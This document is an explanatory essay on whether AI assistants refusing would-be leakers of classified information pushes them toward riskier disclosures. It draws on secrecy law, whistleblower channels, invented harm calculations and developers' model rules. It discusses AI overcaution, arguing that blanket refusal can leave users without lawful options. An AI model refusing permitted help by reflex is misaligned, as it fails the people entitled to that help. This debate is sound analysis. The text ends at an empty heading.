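# Does refusing to help would-be leakers push them toward riskier ways of disclosing secrets?

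## Would-be leakers, secrecy law and the claim about refusal

A would-be leaker is someone who intends or is seriously considering a disclosure that breaks a secrecy law or a binding duty of confidence. Some would-be leakers may ask an AI assistant for advice before they act. For example, an official who believes that a secret programme in her agency is illegal might ask a chatbot how to get documents about it to a reporter. The chatbot can decline and offer nothing else, or it can go through the law with her, the other places she could take her concern, and the likely consequences for her and for people named in the files.

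The argument for refusing to help a would-be leaker is that the disclosure would probably be a crime. Critics of flat refusal answer that an official who is refused help still has the documents and the motive, so she goes ahead with less thought and by a worse route, such as an outlet that publishes files unchecked, an anonymous dump or even a foreign embassy. Moving to another route when one is closed is called displacement, a term from criminology, and giving up the plan is called desistance. No published study appears to have tested how much of each a refusal produces among real leakers. The available evidence is indirect and comes from past leaks, studies of AI refusals and research on what people do when a route closes.

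### What US law forbids

No single American statute makes every disclosure of government secrets a crime. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a report for Congress (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), describes a patchwork of statutes whose application depends on the kind of information, who discloses it, to whom and for what purpose. In leak cases, prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, especially section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code.

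The official in the example would most likely fall under subsection (d) of the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. It covers anyone who lawfully holds a document relating to the national defence and willfully passes it to "any person not entitled to receive it". A reporter without a security clearance is such a person, however careful the newspaper is. For information without a document, the subsection applies only if the leaker also has reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and prosecutors can bring several counts.

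A document can qualify as defence information without a classification stamp. According to Mulligan and Elsea, the government has to show that disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign country, and courts tend to defer to the executive on what counts as defence information. Nobody has been acquitted on the ground that the public interest in the information justified an unlawful disclosure, so the official could be right about the programme and still go to prison. The newspaper runs much less risk. The United States has never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving and publishing a leak, although it has charged other recipients.

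These prosecutions continue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced the October arrest of a CIA contractor accused of passing secrets to a partner, knowing the partner meant to publish them. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) identifies the alleged recipient as a reporter.

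Giving defence information to a foreign government is a separate and much more serious offence under Section 794. The section applies where the person intends, or has reason to believe, that the information will injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The sentence can be any term of years or life imprisonment, or death in limited circumstances, such as when the disclosure exposed an American agent who then died.

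### Where US intelligence staff may lawfully go

A lawful channel is a person or body that the law allows to receive the disclosure, such as an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a regulator or a cleared legislative committee. A 1998 Act created the main channel for intelligence staff. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), another report for Congress, the original Act set out a procedure but gave no specific protection against reprisal. A presidential directive added protection in 2012, Congress then put it into statute, and further legislation in 2018 addressed gaps in protection for contractors.

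The complaint has to concern an "urgent" matter, which in law means a serious or flagrant abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or reprisal for reporting. Disagreement with a policy does not count. An illegal programme should. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* sets out these steps:

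1. The employee reports to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general passes it within those 14 days to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The Director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general does not pass it on, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. Before doing so she must give the Director notice, through the inspector general, and must obtain and follow the Director's instructions on handling the secret material.

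Courts cannot review what the Director or the inspector general does at any of these steps. The third step is also weak because an employee who wants to bypass the agencies needs instructions from the Director, who heads them.

A recent complaint ran into this problem. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint concerning the Director herself, Tulsi Gabbard, alleging that the distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political reasons. Gabbard denied wrongdoing, and two inspectors general found that this allegation did not appear credible. The employee chose to go to the committees anyway, as the law permits. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reported that the inspector general's office then asked for the security instructions "at least monthly" from June. Congressional leaders did not see the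 complaint until February 2026, more than eight months after it was filed. CBS News, in *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, attributed the delay to classification disputes, a government shutdown and turnover in Gabbard's office.

The employee's lawyer offered to brief lawmakers himself, and the Director's general counsel replied that the lawyer or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). The Republican chairman of the House committee thought the complaint was weak, but a colleague with a stronger one would still learn that trying to brief Congress can bring a warning of prosecution. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615,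 Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require inspectors general to supply the security guidance within seven days.

The channel has limits even when it handles complaints on time. It does not protect anyone who gives classified information to the media or to a foreign government. The inspector general must keep a complainant's name confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable in the investigation, but DeVine points out that this duty does not bind a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name. DeVine also presents an argument close to the displacement claim. Staff who trust the official process are arguably more likely to use it, and a lack of trust can raise the chance that an employee complains outside proper channels and compromises secrets. He adds that a lack of trust can also leave wrongdoing unreported. A blocked channel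 may therefore lead employees to disclose elsewhere or to stay silent, and DeVine does not estimate how often either happens.

### Britain, the European Union and private employers

British law treats intelligence staff more strictly than other officials. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) explain that, under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence without authorisation, and prosecutors need not show that the disclosure did damage. The same rule applies to "notified persons", whom the government has formally told that they are covered by it. Other Crown servants and government contractors commit an offence only if the disclosure is damaging. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older parliamentary briefing, lists six kinds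 of protected information, including defence and international relations, and puts prosecutions at fewer than one a year.

The defence in section 1 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989* is that the accused did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the material concerned security or intelligence or, where the offence requires damage, that disclosure would be damaging. An official who leaks documents because she has read and understood them can hardly use this defence. Section 10 sets a maximum sentence of two years for most offences under the Act, a fifth of the American maximum.

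In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence for anyone charged with unauthorised disclosure under the Act. It also proposed an independent commissioner to investigate concerns from public servants and civilians. The Independent's *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act* reported that the defence would require both the subject and the manner of the disclosure to be in the public interest. A defendant who had gone to a careful newspaper would therefore have a stronger defence than one who had dumped the same files online.

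The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive already sets conditions of this sort for going public, though for a different population. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and public procurement. Under Article 15, they keep that protection after a public disclosure in two situations. In the first, they have already reported to the competent authority, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed, normally three months. In the second, they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. Article 3 leaves national and EU rules on classified information unchanged, so the Directive does not authorise officials to show secret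 documents to the press.

Britain's workplace whistleblowing law, the Employment Rights Act 1996, does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. The government is reviewing the Act, and Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) describes a consultation, open until 8 January 2027, on whether to protect more kinds of people and cover more kinds of wrongdoing, partly because of risks from the growing use of AI.

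A private confidentiality agreement is a much weaker barrier than any of these statutes. An employee who breaks one usually faces dismissal or a lawsuit, and the agreement cannot lawfully forbid some disclosures. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe two such limits in American law in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. A federal securities rule bars companies from impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee reveal a trade secret to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials, or in a sealed court filing, provided the aim is to report suspected wrongdoing. Revealing it to the press or a competitor remains unlawful.

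Many employees do not know this. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI worker reported having known of no government channel and having believed that using one would breach the confidentiality agreement. Another thought that approaching journalists anonymously might work best for urgent concerns, but preferred a more structured channel if one existed. These are single quotations, and the survey's full results had not been published, so they cannot show how common either view is. They do show that a would-be leaker may go to the press because she is mistaken about her other options.

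### The routes and what each one risks

The official's choice is wider than telling a reporter or keeping quiet. A careful outlet is a publisher that checks material, withholds details that could hurt people, and takes steps to protect its source. A careless route is a disclosure without those safeguards. The main options, with their position under the US statutes, are these:

| Route | Who reviews the material before it spreads | Position under US law |
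|---|---|---|
| Inspector general or intelligence committee, by the set procedure | Cleared officials | Lawful, with protection against reprisal |
| Careful outlet | Reporters and editors | Section 793, up to ten years |
| Outlet that posts files as received | Hardly anyone | Section 793, up to ten years |
| Unredacted dump or chat group | Nobody | Section 793, up to ten years |
| Foreign government | Nobody on the public's behalf | Section 794, up to life, or death in some cases |

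The three middle rows have the same maximum penalty. Liability under Section 793 depends on whether the recipient was entitled to the material, and an experienced national security editor is no more entitled to it than the members of a chat group. A judge may consider the difference at sentencing, but a leaker has no reason to choose the editor based on the offence alone. Only her own judgement or somebody's advice could steer her towards the more careful of the two illegal routes.

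How bad a route is depends on whose risk one counts, so any claim that a chatbot's reply "reduces harm" needs to specify for whom. The source risks prison and the loss of her career and clearance. The content can endanger third parties and national security by revealing an informant's name, a unit's location or a method of interception that stops working once its target reads about it. The public risks an illegal programme continuing because nobody outside hears of it. A route that lowers one of these risks can raise another. A complaint to an inspector general is the safest route for an informant named in the material, but may be the worst for the public if it sits unanswered for eight months. An anonymous dump might hide the source better than a meeting with a reporter would, and still expose everyone named in the files.

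### What a chatbot can reply

Replies to the official's question can range from no help to full help, and much of the disagreement about refusal comes from people having different replies in mind.

A blanket refusal is a refusal to discuss anything further once a plan to break secrecy law comes up, so the official does not learn that an inspector general exists. Deflection is softer in tone and offers sympathy, general information or a referral, but not what she asked for. For example, a reply might acknowledge that her position is hard, say that whistleblowing law is complicated and suggest a lawyer. A good referral can help her a great deal, but a vague one may help her no more than a blanket refusal would.

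Harm-reduction guidance means discussing the law, options and consequences with someone who may go ahead, to make the outcome less harmful, without helping to carry out the breach. For this official, it would cover the ten-year maximum penalty, the lack of a public-interest defence, and the 14-day and seven-day steps of the lawful channel, which can stall. It would also cover the danger to people named in the documents and the difference between a publisher that reviews material and one that does not. It might include asking her questions, such as whether she has seen the legal opinion behind the programme or is inferring that there is none.

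Operational help is practical aid in committing the breach, such as getting the material out of the building or avoiding detection afterwards. Section 793 punishes conspirators as heavily as the leaker, so a human friend who agreed to help could face the same ten-year prison sentence.

The boundary between harm-reduction guidance and operational help is sometimes blurred. Explaining that some newspapers consult the government before they publish secrets is guidance, and drafting the covering message to one of them is operational help. Naming the three outlets with the best record is somewhere between the two. Developers' written rules draw the boundary differently, and anyone who wants to test the displacement claim fairly has to define it before comparing anything. Below, "engagement" means harm-reduction guidance, not operational help.

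### The displacement claim in exact form

Everyone in the debate can accept that refusing to help stops some would-be leakers and leads some of the others to disclose secrets more carelessly. The claim that refusal does more harm than engagement is true if the harm from this carelessness outweighs the harm refusal prevents by stopping more people.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that 100 determined users ask a chatbot the official's question. A disclosure through a careful outlet does one unit of harm, and a disclosure by a careless route does five.

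| Reply | Stop | Careful outlet | Careless route | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 × 1 + 40 × 5 = 220 |
| Engagement | 25 | 55 | 20 | 55 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 155 |

Refusal stops 15 more people than engagement does but causes 65 more units of harm. Engagement moves 20 people off careless routes, which prevents four units of harm per person, or 80 in all, while the 15 extra people who go ahead add one unit each.

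The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *D* be the number of extra people who stop under refusal (here 15), *M* the number of extra people who take a careless route under refusal (here 20), and *r* the harm of a careless disclosure divided by the harm of a careful one (here 5). As long as *M* is above zero, refusal does more harm when

*M* × (*r* − 1) > *D*, or equivalently *r* > 1 + *D*/*M*.

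With these numbers, the threshold is 1 + 15/20 = 1.75. If a careless disclosure is 1.75 times as harmful as a careful one, both replies lead to a total harm of 90. Below that ratio, refusal is the better policy.

The result depends heavily on *M*. If refusal still stops 15 more people than engagement does, but engagement moves only three people off careless routes, then engagement leaves 25 who stop, 38 who use a careful outlet and 37 who use a careless route. The threshold rises to 6, and refusal does slightly better, at 220 against 223. If engagement moves nobody to a safer route, it does worse than refusal at every value of *r*. Defenders of the displacement claim therefore need to show that a conversation changes which route people take and does not talk too many of them out of stopping, as well as that careless leaks are terrible.

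Referral to a human adviser would be a third row in the table, with its own split of the 100 and the same calculation.

The sum leaves out several things that could reverse its result, including the benefit of exposing wrongdoing. Engagement produces 75 disclosures and refusal 60. The 15 additional disclosures count in engagement's favour if the programmes really are illegal and exposure ends them, but they bring no such benefit if the leakers have misread what they saw. The column of people who stop is also too coarse, because it groups an official who gives up in despair with one who takes her complaint to an inspector general.

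The calculation also omits harm to the source, which would favor refusal. Suppose that each disclosure, by whatever route, harms the leaker by the same fixed amount through prison time and a lost career. Because engagement leads to 15 additional leakers, refusal becomes the better reply once that harm exceeds about 4.3 units per person (65 divided by 15). A careful outlet that protected its sources would raise this threshold.

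The 100 determined users in the table all arrived with a plan, but people also come to a real chatbot because they are angry after a bad week, curious, or writing a novel. If there were 900 of these users for every 100 determined ones, and none of the 900 would leak after a refusal, engagement would lose its whole advantage if it led 65 of them, about 7 percent, to make even a careful disclosure. It would also lose that advantage if it led 13 of them, under 1.5 percent, to make a careless one.

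## The case for refusing

One reason to refuse is that some users would leak only after some encouragement. Defenders of secrecy law also have arguments about officials who are already determined to leak, and most of these arguments predate chatbots.

### Who should decide what stays secret

An official who leaks substitutes her own judgement for the procedures an elected government has set up to decide what stays secret. She promised to follow those procedures when she took the job, and voters cannot remove her if she judges badly. She may also know too little to judge well. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a case about a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, the US Supreme Court reasoned that an agent who relies on his own judgement of what is harmful may reveal something that the agency, with its wider knowledge, would have known was dangerous.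 For example, a date or a place name can look harmless to someone who does not know which informant was there.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar develops this argument in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), though he accepts that some leaks are justified. Judges and legislators depend on the executive for much of what they know about secret activity, so an unauthorised disclosure is sometimes the only effective check on it. But leakers and the editors who publish their material are accountable to nobody, and they can use secrets for partisan or private ends. Sagar considers a disclosure justified if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, does not endanger public safety disproportionately, and is no broader than necessary. He also wants the discloser to identify herself so that the public can judge her motives.

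An anonymous user cannot prove any of this to a chatbot, and motive is especially hard to establish. In 1984, Samuel Morison, a US Navy analyst, gave *Jane's Defence Weekly* satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He said he wanted the public to know about the Soviet naval build-up, but he was also hoping for a full-time job with the publisher. If he had told a chatbot only the first reason, it could not have discovered the second.

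Still, Sagar's conditions suggest good questions for someone who is about to leak. An assistant could ask the official how strong her evidence is and whether she needs to disclose the whole file or only two pages of it. If the assistant refuses at once, she may never hear those questions.

The appeal to the law has a different weakness, which the legal scholar David Pozen describes in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013). American governments condemn leaks in public but punish very few of them. Pozen argues that this leniency serves the executive. Senior officials leak to test a policy or win an argument, and because the press is full of real leaks, the White House can plant information that passes for a leak. Sagar replied, in *Creaky Leviathan* (2013), that prosecutions are rare more because the law is hard to enforce than because of strategy. On either account, the fact that a disclosure is illegal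 does not show that it is harmful, or even that the government minds. But this leniency probably offers little protection to the official in the example, because the leaks that Pozen describes as useful to the executive come largely from senior people, and a junior employee with proof of an illegal programme is much more likely to be prosecuted.

### What an assistant cannot check

The assistant has only the official's account of the programme. It cannot check whether a court approved the programme or whether the intelligence committees have been briefed, and she may not know either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this lack of context as one reason for having written rules for its models, since an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what happens afterwards.

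A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exposing an illegal programme does one unit of good and that exposing a lawful one by mistake does four units of harm. If *p* is the probability that the programme is illegal, disclosure does more good than harm only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, or *p* > 4/5.

One person's description, without the details, will rarely justify 80 percent confidence. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct decision would do good, the required confidence would be 90 percent.

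This threshold applies to the official's decision to disclose, though, while the assistant is deciding how to reply. If she will disclose anyway, refusing does not keep a lawful programme secret, and the assistant loses a chance to ask whether she has seen the legal opinion behind it. The calculation supports refusal only to the extent that refusal stops people from disclosing.

She also cannot lawfully show the assistant her proof. A chatbot company is no more entitled to defence information than a newspaper is, so pasting in a page of the file could be an offence under Section 793. A conversation meant to reduce harm might therefore lead her to put secrets on the company's servers. I think this is a serious objection to a long, probing conversation, although an assistant could reduce the risk by telling her at the start to leave out names, documents and operational details.

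The user might also be a foreign intelligence officer, or an honest official whose supposed reporter is one, and the assistant cannot rule out either. Operational help could be of considerable use to a spy, but harm-reduction guidance would add little because the ten-year maximum sentence and the inspector general's deadlines are public. Warning a deceived official that recipients are not always who they claim to be would help him more than silence.

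### One reply for everyone who sends the message

A chatbot gives much the same reply to everyone who sends much the same message, so its developer has to choose the reply that works best across all of them, whereas a friend advising the official is deciding about one person. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies this reasoning to politics. In one example, a user who says he is a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The approved answer gives him general arguments but no persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get such material by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. Similarly, anyone who can imitate a sincere whistleblower can get the reply that would help one.

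A policy of refusing also applies to everyone who asks for help leaking secrets, including impulsive employees, spies, and officials who would have taken their complaints to the inspector general if they had known they could. Nobody has published data on how many requests come from each group.

### Complicity

Some defenders of refusal would favor it even if engaging with would-be leakers led to less harm overall. They think a developer is responsible for what its product helps people do, and much less responsible for what people do after being refused.

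The law on aiding and abetting draws a similar line. A person who helps someone commit a crime can be guilty of that crime, even if the two never agreed on a plan. The federal statute, section 2 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence, so advice can be enough. The main requirements, which the Supreme Court set out in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), are that the helper does something that furthers the crime, however small, and intends to bring the crime about, knowing beforehand what it involves. A man who drives a robber to the bank to help with the robbery is therefore guilty, while a garage is not guilty if it sold the robber petrol that morning without knowing his plans.

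Knowing about someone's wrongdoing is usually not enough to make a person legally liable for aiding it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this civil claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

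An assistant that explains penalties and lawful channels is very different from the getaway driver, because its help is not meant to make the leak succeed. An assistant that drafts the covering message to a newspaper is much closer to one. The American Bar Association's model rules draw a similar line for lawyers, who may not assist in conduct they know is criminal but may discuss the legal consequences of any course of action a client proposes. Courts have not settled how the intent requirement applies to a chatbot, which has no obvious intentions of its own, and a cautious company may not want to be the test case.

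That caution protects the company first. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. If the official gets a refusal and then posts the files unredacted, the informants named in them are worse off, but nobody is likely to trace the damage to the refusal. A developer can therefore have good reasons to refuse even when refusing increases the total harm.

### Irreversible harm and the value of delay

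An official who stays silent now can still disclose a secret later, but nobody can take it back once it is published. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway. Japan could have inferred from the story that the Americans were reading its naval code. It appears not to have done so, but if it had, the United States could have lost its best source on the Japanese fleet.

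Waiting is valuable when a mistaken disclosure is permanent and a mistaken refusal is not. Refusal adds some delay, during which the official may calm down, talk to a lawyer or learn that the programme was lawful after all. Some people will give up on leaking, and the argument from delay depends heavily on how many do, which is a question for the research on closed routes.

This argument has two weaknesses. Silence can also do permanent harm, for instance if the programme involves unlawful detention or killing, and governments overstate the danger of disclosure. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued the government's case before the Supreme Court against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.

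The delay may also be short. If an official is refused an explanation of Section 793 or the inspector general's procedure, they can find the text of both online in a few minutes. That weakens the displacement claim too, since a refusal that is so easy to get around is unlikely to drive many people to a foreign embassy.

### False confidence

Guidance can also harm the person who receives it. Advice short enough for a frightened official to absorb leaves out most of what determines whether investigators will identify her and what effects her disclosure will have. She may learn a few rules and feel prepared, but be unable to tell when the rules no longer fit her circumstances. Without the advice, fear might have stopped her. On this argument, someone who needs a chatbot to explain the risks of leaking is probably not equipped to handle them.

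The objection applies strongly to operational help and to anything that makes an illegal route sound manageable. Even telling an official, accurately, that some newspapers consult the government before publishing could reassure her too much, and chatbots' tendency to flatter users would make this worse. The objection applies less to guidance that is mostly bad news. An official who learns that the courts have never accepted a public-interest defence, and that her career is likely to end whether or not she goes to prison, should become less confident.

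### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's rules show how a large developer has turned these concerns into instructions. The wording discussed here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later versions, from December 2025 and August 2026, with changes that mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how a model describes its own limits. For these versions, the notes mention refusals only in conversations with teenagers and announce no change to the general rules on illicit requests, although both versions also contain small edits that the notes do not itemise.

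The October text has no rule for users who want to leak. Whistleblowing comes up only as something the model must not do on its own initiative, so the official's question falls under the general rules on illicit behaviour. OpenAI also says that it monitors conversations automatically and, after human review, may refer cases involving severe public safety risks to the police.

Those rules forbid detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities. Once a user indicates illicit intent, the assistant should also withhold guidance and improvements to the user's plan, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". It may still give neutral facts about the consequences and gently suggest alternatives. Under a lower-ranking guideline, the assistant should preferably use what OpenAI calls safe completion, briefly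 explaining the limit and then giving whatever help is permissible. But under the same guideline, it should simply refuse when illicit intent is explicit.

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to the official's position. A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The approved reply declines, then offers help with appealing the insurer's decision or finding a patient advocate. OpenAI marks a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, because the user's goal is permissible even though the method is not. Stopping an illegal programme is also a permissible goal. Applied to her question, the rules seem to work out as follows:

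| What the official writes | Reply that the October 2025 rules favour |
|---|---|
| She asks what Section 793 forbids | A factual answer |
| She believes a programme is illegal and asks what she can do | Lawful options, with a suggestion to see a lawyer |
| She plans to leak and asks what could happen to her | Consequences and alternatives, though a plain refusal is defensible |
| She plans to leak and asks how to get the files out | Refusal, possibly with consequences and alternatives |

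Under OpenAI's rules, its models should decline the illegal part of a request and offer alternatives. Critics who treat this as a blanket refusal are objecting to something OpenAI mostly does not ask for. However, the rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them.

The rules also disadvantage honest users. An official who asks about the statute in the abstract gets an answer, but one who admits her plan may get less help. The assistant may not ask about her intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so she cannot count on being able to explain herself. Users who notice this will learn to hide their plans, which will give the assistant less reason to warn them.

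These rules let the assistant point the official to the inspector general, but they appear to keep it from helping her choose the less dangerous of two illegal routes, which is the help that matters most for the displacement claim. If she has already tried the inspector general and now means to post the files online, telling her that a careful newspaper would be less dangerous looks like improving an illicit plan, which the rules forbid. OpenAI generally instructs the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible if doing nothing is the safer mistake, but doing nothing is not safer if the displacement claim is right.

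## The case for harm-reduction guidance

OpenAI's rules let an assistant warn an official who is considering a leak that she could go to prison, and point her to the inspector general. Supporters of harm-reduction guidance want the assistant to continue the conversation if she replies that she has already decided to leak. Harm reduction comes from public health work with people who use drugs.

In the early 1980s, people who injected drugs were catching hepatitis B, and soon HIV, from shared syringes. Drug users in Amsterdam campaigned for clean syringes, and a needle exchange opened there in 1984. In *AIDS and Drug Misuse* (1988), Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs judged HIV a greater danger to individuals and the public than drug use itself, so services had to reach people who were not ready to stop. The council ranked its aims in order: ending the sharing of equipment, moving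 people from injecting drugs to swallowing them, reducing their use, and finally abstinence. A clinic could therefore count it as a success when a patient stopped sharing equipment, even if that patient never quit drugs.

A similar ranking for the official would put giving up the plan or using a lawful channel first, a limited disclosure through a careful outlet second, and an unredacted dump last. Anyone who refuses all help is aiming only for the first of these.

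Uruguay's approach to illegal abortion is a better precedent for guidance than needle exchanges, which hand out equipment and so are closer to operational help. Abortion was a crime there in most circumstances until 2012. In the early 2000s, doctors at a public maternity hospital in Montevideo began seeing women before and after illegal abortions. They discussed the alternatives and the risks of each method beforehand and treated complications afterwards, but did not perform the abortion or supply the drug that most of the women used. The health ministry adopted the approach in 2004. The doctors did discuss how women took the drug, which is more practical detail than the guidance considered here would give a leaker.

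### Where the analogy weakens

Someone who injects drugs takes most of the risk herself, whereas an informant named in a secret file never agreed to any. Needle exchanges also protect third parties, such as sexual partners and children, but even a careful leak can expose an informant who would have been safe if the official had not leaked.

Whether the informant should object to the conversation depends on what the official would do without it. Take the 100 determined users in the earlier invented example, and suppose that each file names one informant, who has a 10 percent chance of being harmed by a careful disclosure and a 50 percent chance of being harmed by a careless one. Under refusal, the 20 careful and 40 careless disclosures would harm 22 informants on average. Under engagement, the 55 careful and 20 careless disclosures would harm 15.5. An informant who did not know which official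 had his file would therefore be safer under engagement, even though it produces 15 more leaks. If engagement still produced 15 more leaks but reduced the number of careless ones by only three, it would harm 22.3 informants on average, and he would be very slightly safer under refusal.

The analogy is also weaker because a leak usually happens once. A drug worker may see the same person every week for years, so advice ignored at first can still help later. The official may send one message and never come back. It is also less clear that she "will not stop". Dependence makes it hard to give up a drug even for someone who wants to, but the official's plan rests on a belief about the programme, and one new fact could change that belief. Whether guidance encourages people who would otherwise have given up is an empirical question that harm reduction in medicine has also faced.

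One difference favours engagement. Exposing an illegal programme can benefit the public, and injecting heroin has no comparable benefit.

### An engaged reply

Suppose the official writes that she works for an intelligence agency, is sure that one of its programmes is illegal, and will post the files online this weekend. She asks how bad it could get for her. A blanket refusal would be a single sentence, such as "I can't help with disclosing classified information." An engaged reply might read:

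> I won't help you get the files out or post them, and I'd ask you not to paste or describe them here. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and no American court has acquitted anyone because the public needed to know. People named in the files could be hurt, and you couldn't undo that. Have you been to the inspector general? That's legal and can lead to the intelligence committees, although it can be slow and sometimes stalls. A lawyer who handles security clearance and whistleblower cases can help you use that route, but you shouldn't share classified details with the lawyer until you've both settled how to do so lawfully. How do you know the programme is illegal, and could someone show that without the names and methods? Posting everything is the most dangerous option for the people in those files. A newspaper that checks material and holds back details would endanger fewer of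 them, but giving it the files would still be a crime. What happens if you wait past this weekend?

The reply states the penalty first and bluntly, because a softer version could give the would-be leaker the false confidence that defenders of refusal worry about. The reply succeeds if the penalty frightens her into giving up.

The question about the inspector general matters because some people never learn that a lawful channel exists, like the AI worker who had not heard of a government one. The right channel also depends on the employer. Someone in a civilian department outside the intelligence agencies might need the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government staff. The assistant can ask what kind of agency she works for without asking which one. If she has already complained and heard nothing, it can explain how to approach the committees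 lawfully.

Telling an official who is considering a leak only to "consult a lawyer" is deflection. Most lawyers have never handled a clearance case, and a lawyer without clearance has no more right to see classified files than a reporter does. The official also needs to know what kind of lawyer to look for and what to leave out of the first call.

If an assistant asks a would-be leaker whether she can show the wrongdoing without the names and methods, she may find that most of her file is irrelevant. For example, if her complaint is that no court approved a surveillance programme, the evidence might be a date and the lack of a court order, and the identities of the people under surveillance would add nothing. The assistant should not go through the file and help her choose the pages, because it would then be editing the leak.

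The comparison with a newspaper is general. The reply does not name an outlet or explain how to contact one.

Defenders of refusal want delay, and this reply also gives her a reason to wait. Another week will probably change little if the programme has run for six years, but it matters more if the programme is holding someone unlawfully, and the assistant should acknowledge that.

An engaged reply would withhold all operational help, including advice on how the official could hide her identity or prepare documents for release. She may go to prison because nobody told her how to protect herself, and someone who works with drug users might compare this to withholding clean needles. But the same advice would also help spies avoid detection, and it would make leaking easier for everyone who asks. This kind of harm-reduction guidance therefore does more to protect the people in the files than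 to protect the official if she goes ahead with the leak.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic gives its assistant, Claude, more room for such a conversation than OpenAI does, although it leaves much to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should never regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. They consider failing to provide useful information, or to support someone looking for important resources, a direct downside of refusing.

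They also ask Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best reply for all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. It can grant others even if most users mean harm, because the answer would do little damage or greatly benefit everyone else.

This exercise gives a clearer result when applied separately to each part of the official's request. Telling 1,000 people the maximum sentence and the inspector general's procedure may help the honest employees a lot, and it gives the spies among them almost nothing. If the same people learn how to get files past security, a few spies could do enormous damage. A blanket refusal withholds the useful information along with the dangerous instructions.

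In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to consider its counterfactual impact, such as whether the information is freely available, and how severe and reversible the harm would be. The penalties and procedures are public, so explaining them adds little risk, but a leak is irreversible and the informant has not consented. Claude should also weigh whether it would cause the harm directly. In the constitution's example, a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar is less culpable than one who breaks into a house himself, though both may have done wrong.

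Two passages in the constitution count against engagement. One lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the values Claude must weigh, though the list is unranked and also includes access to information and political freedom. The other treats stated intent as a reason to withhold help. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if he says he wants it to kill his sister. The official who announces her plan resembles that user. Even then, Claude may discuss the intention to do harm, as much of the engaged reply does.

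Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the line between reducing harm and enabling it can be unclear. They give the example of someone asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, where the answer can prevent an accident or help someone cause harm. The sentence about the newspaper could likewise save an informant or make an illegal disclosure look respectable.

No published guideline from Anthropic or OpenAI appears to cover users who plan to leak state secrets. Anthropic's constitution discusses what Claude should do if it discovers an operator's fraud during its own work, which is a different problem. Anthropic also uses narrower guidelines in training and does not publish all of them, so it may have an unpublished rule on leaks.

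### Safe completions

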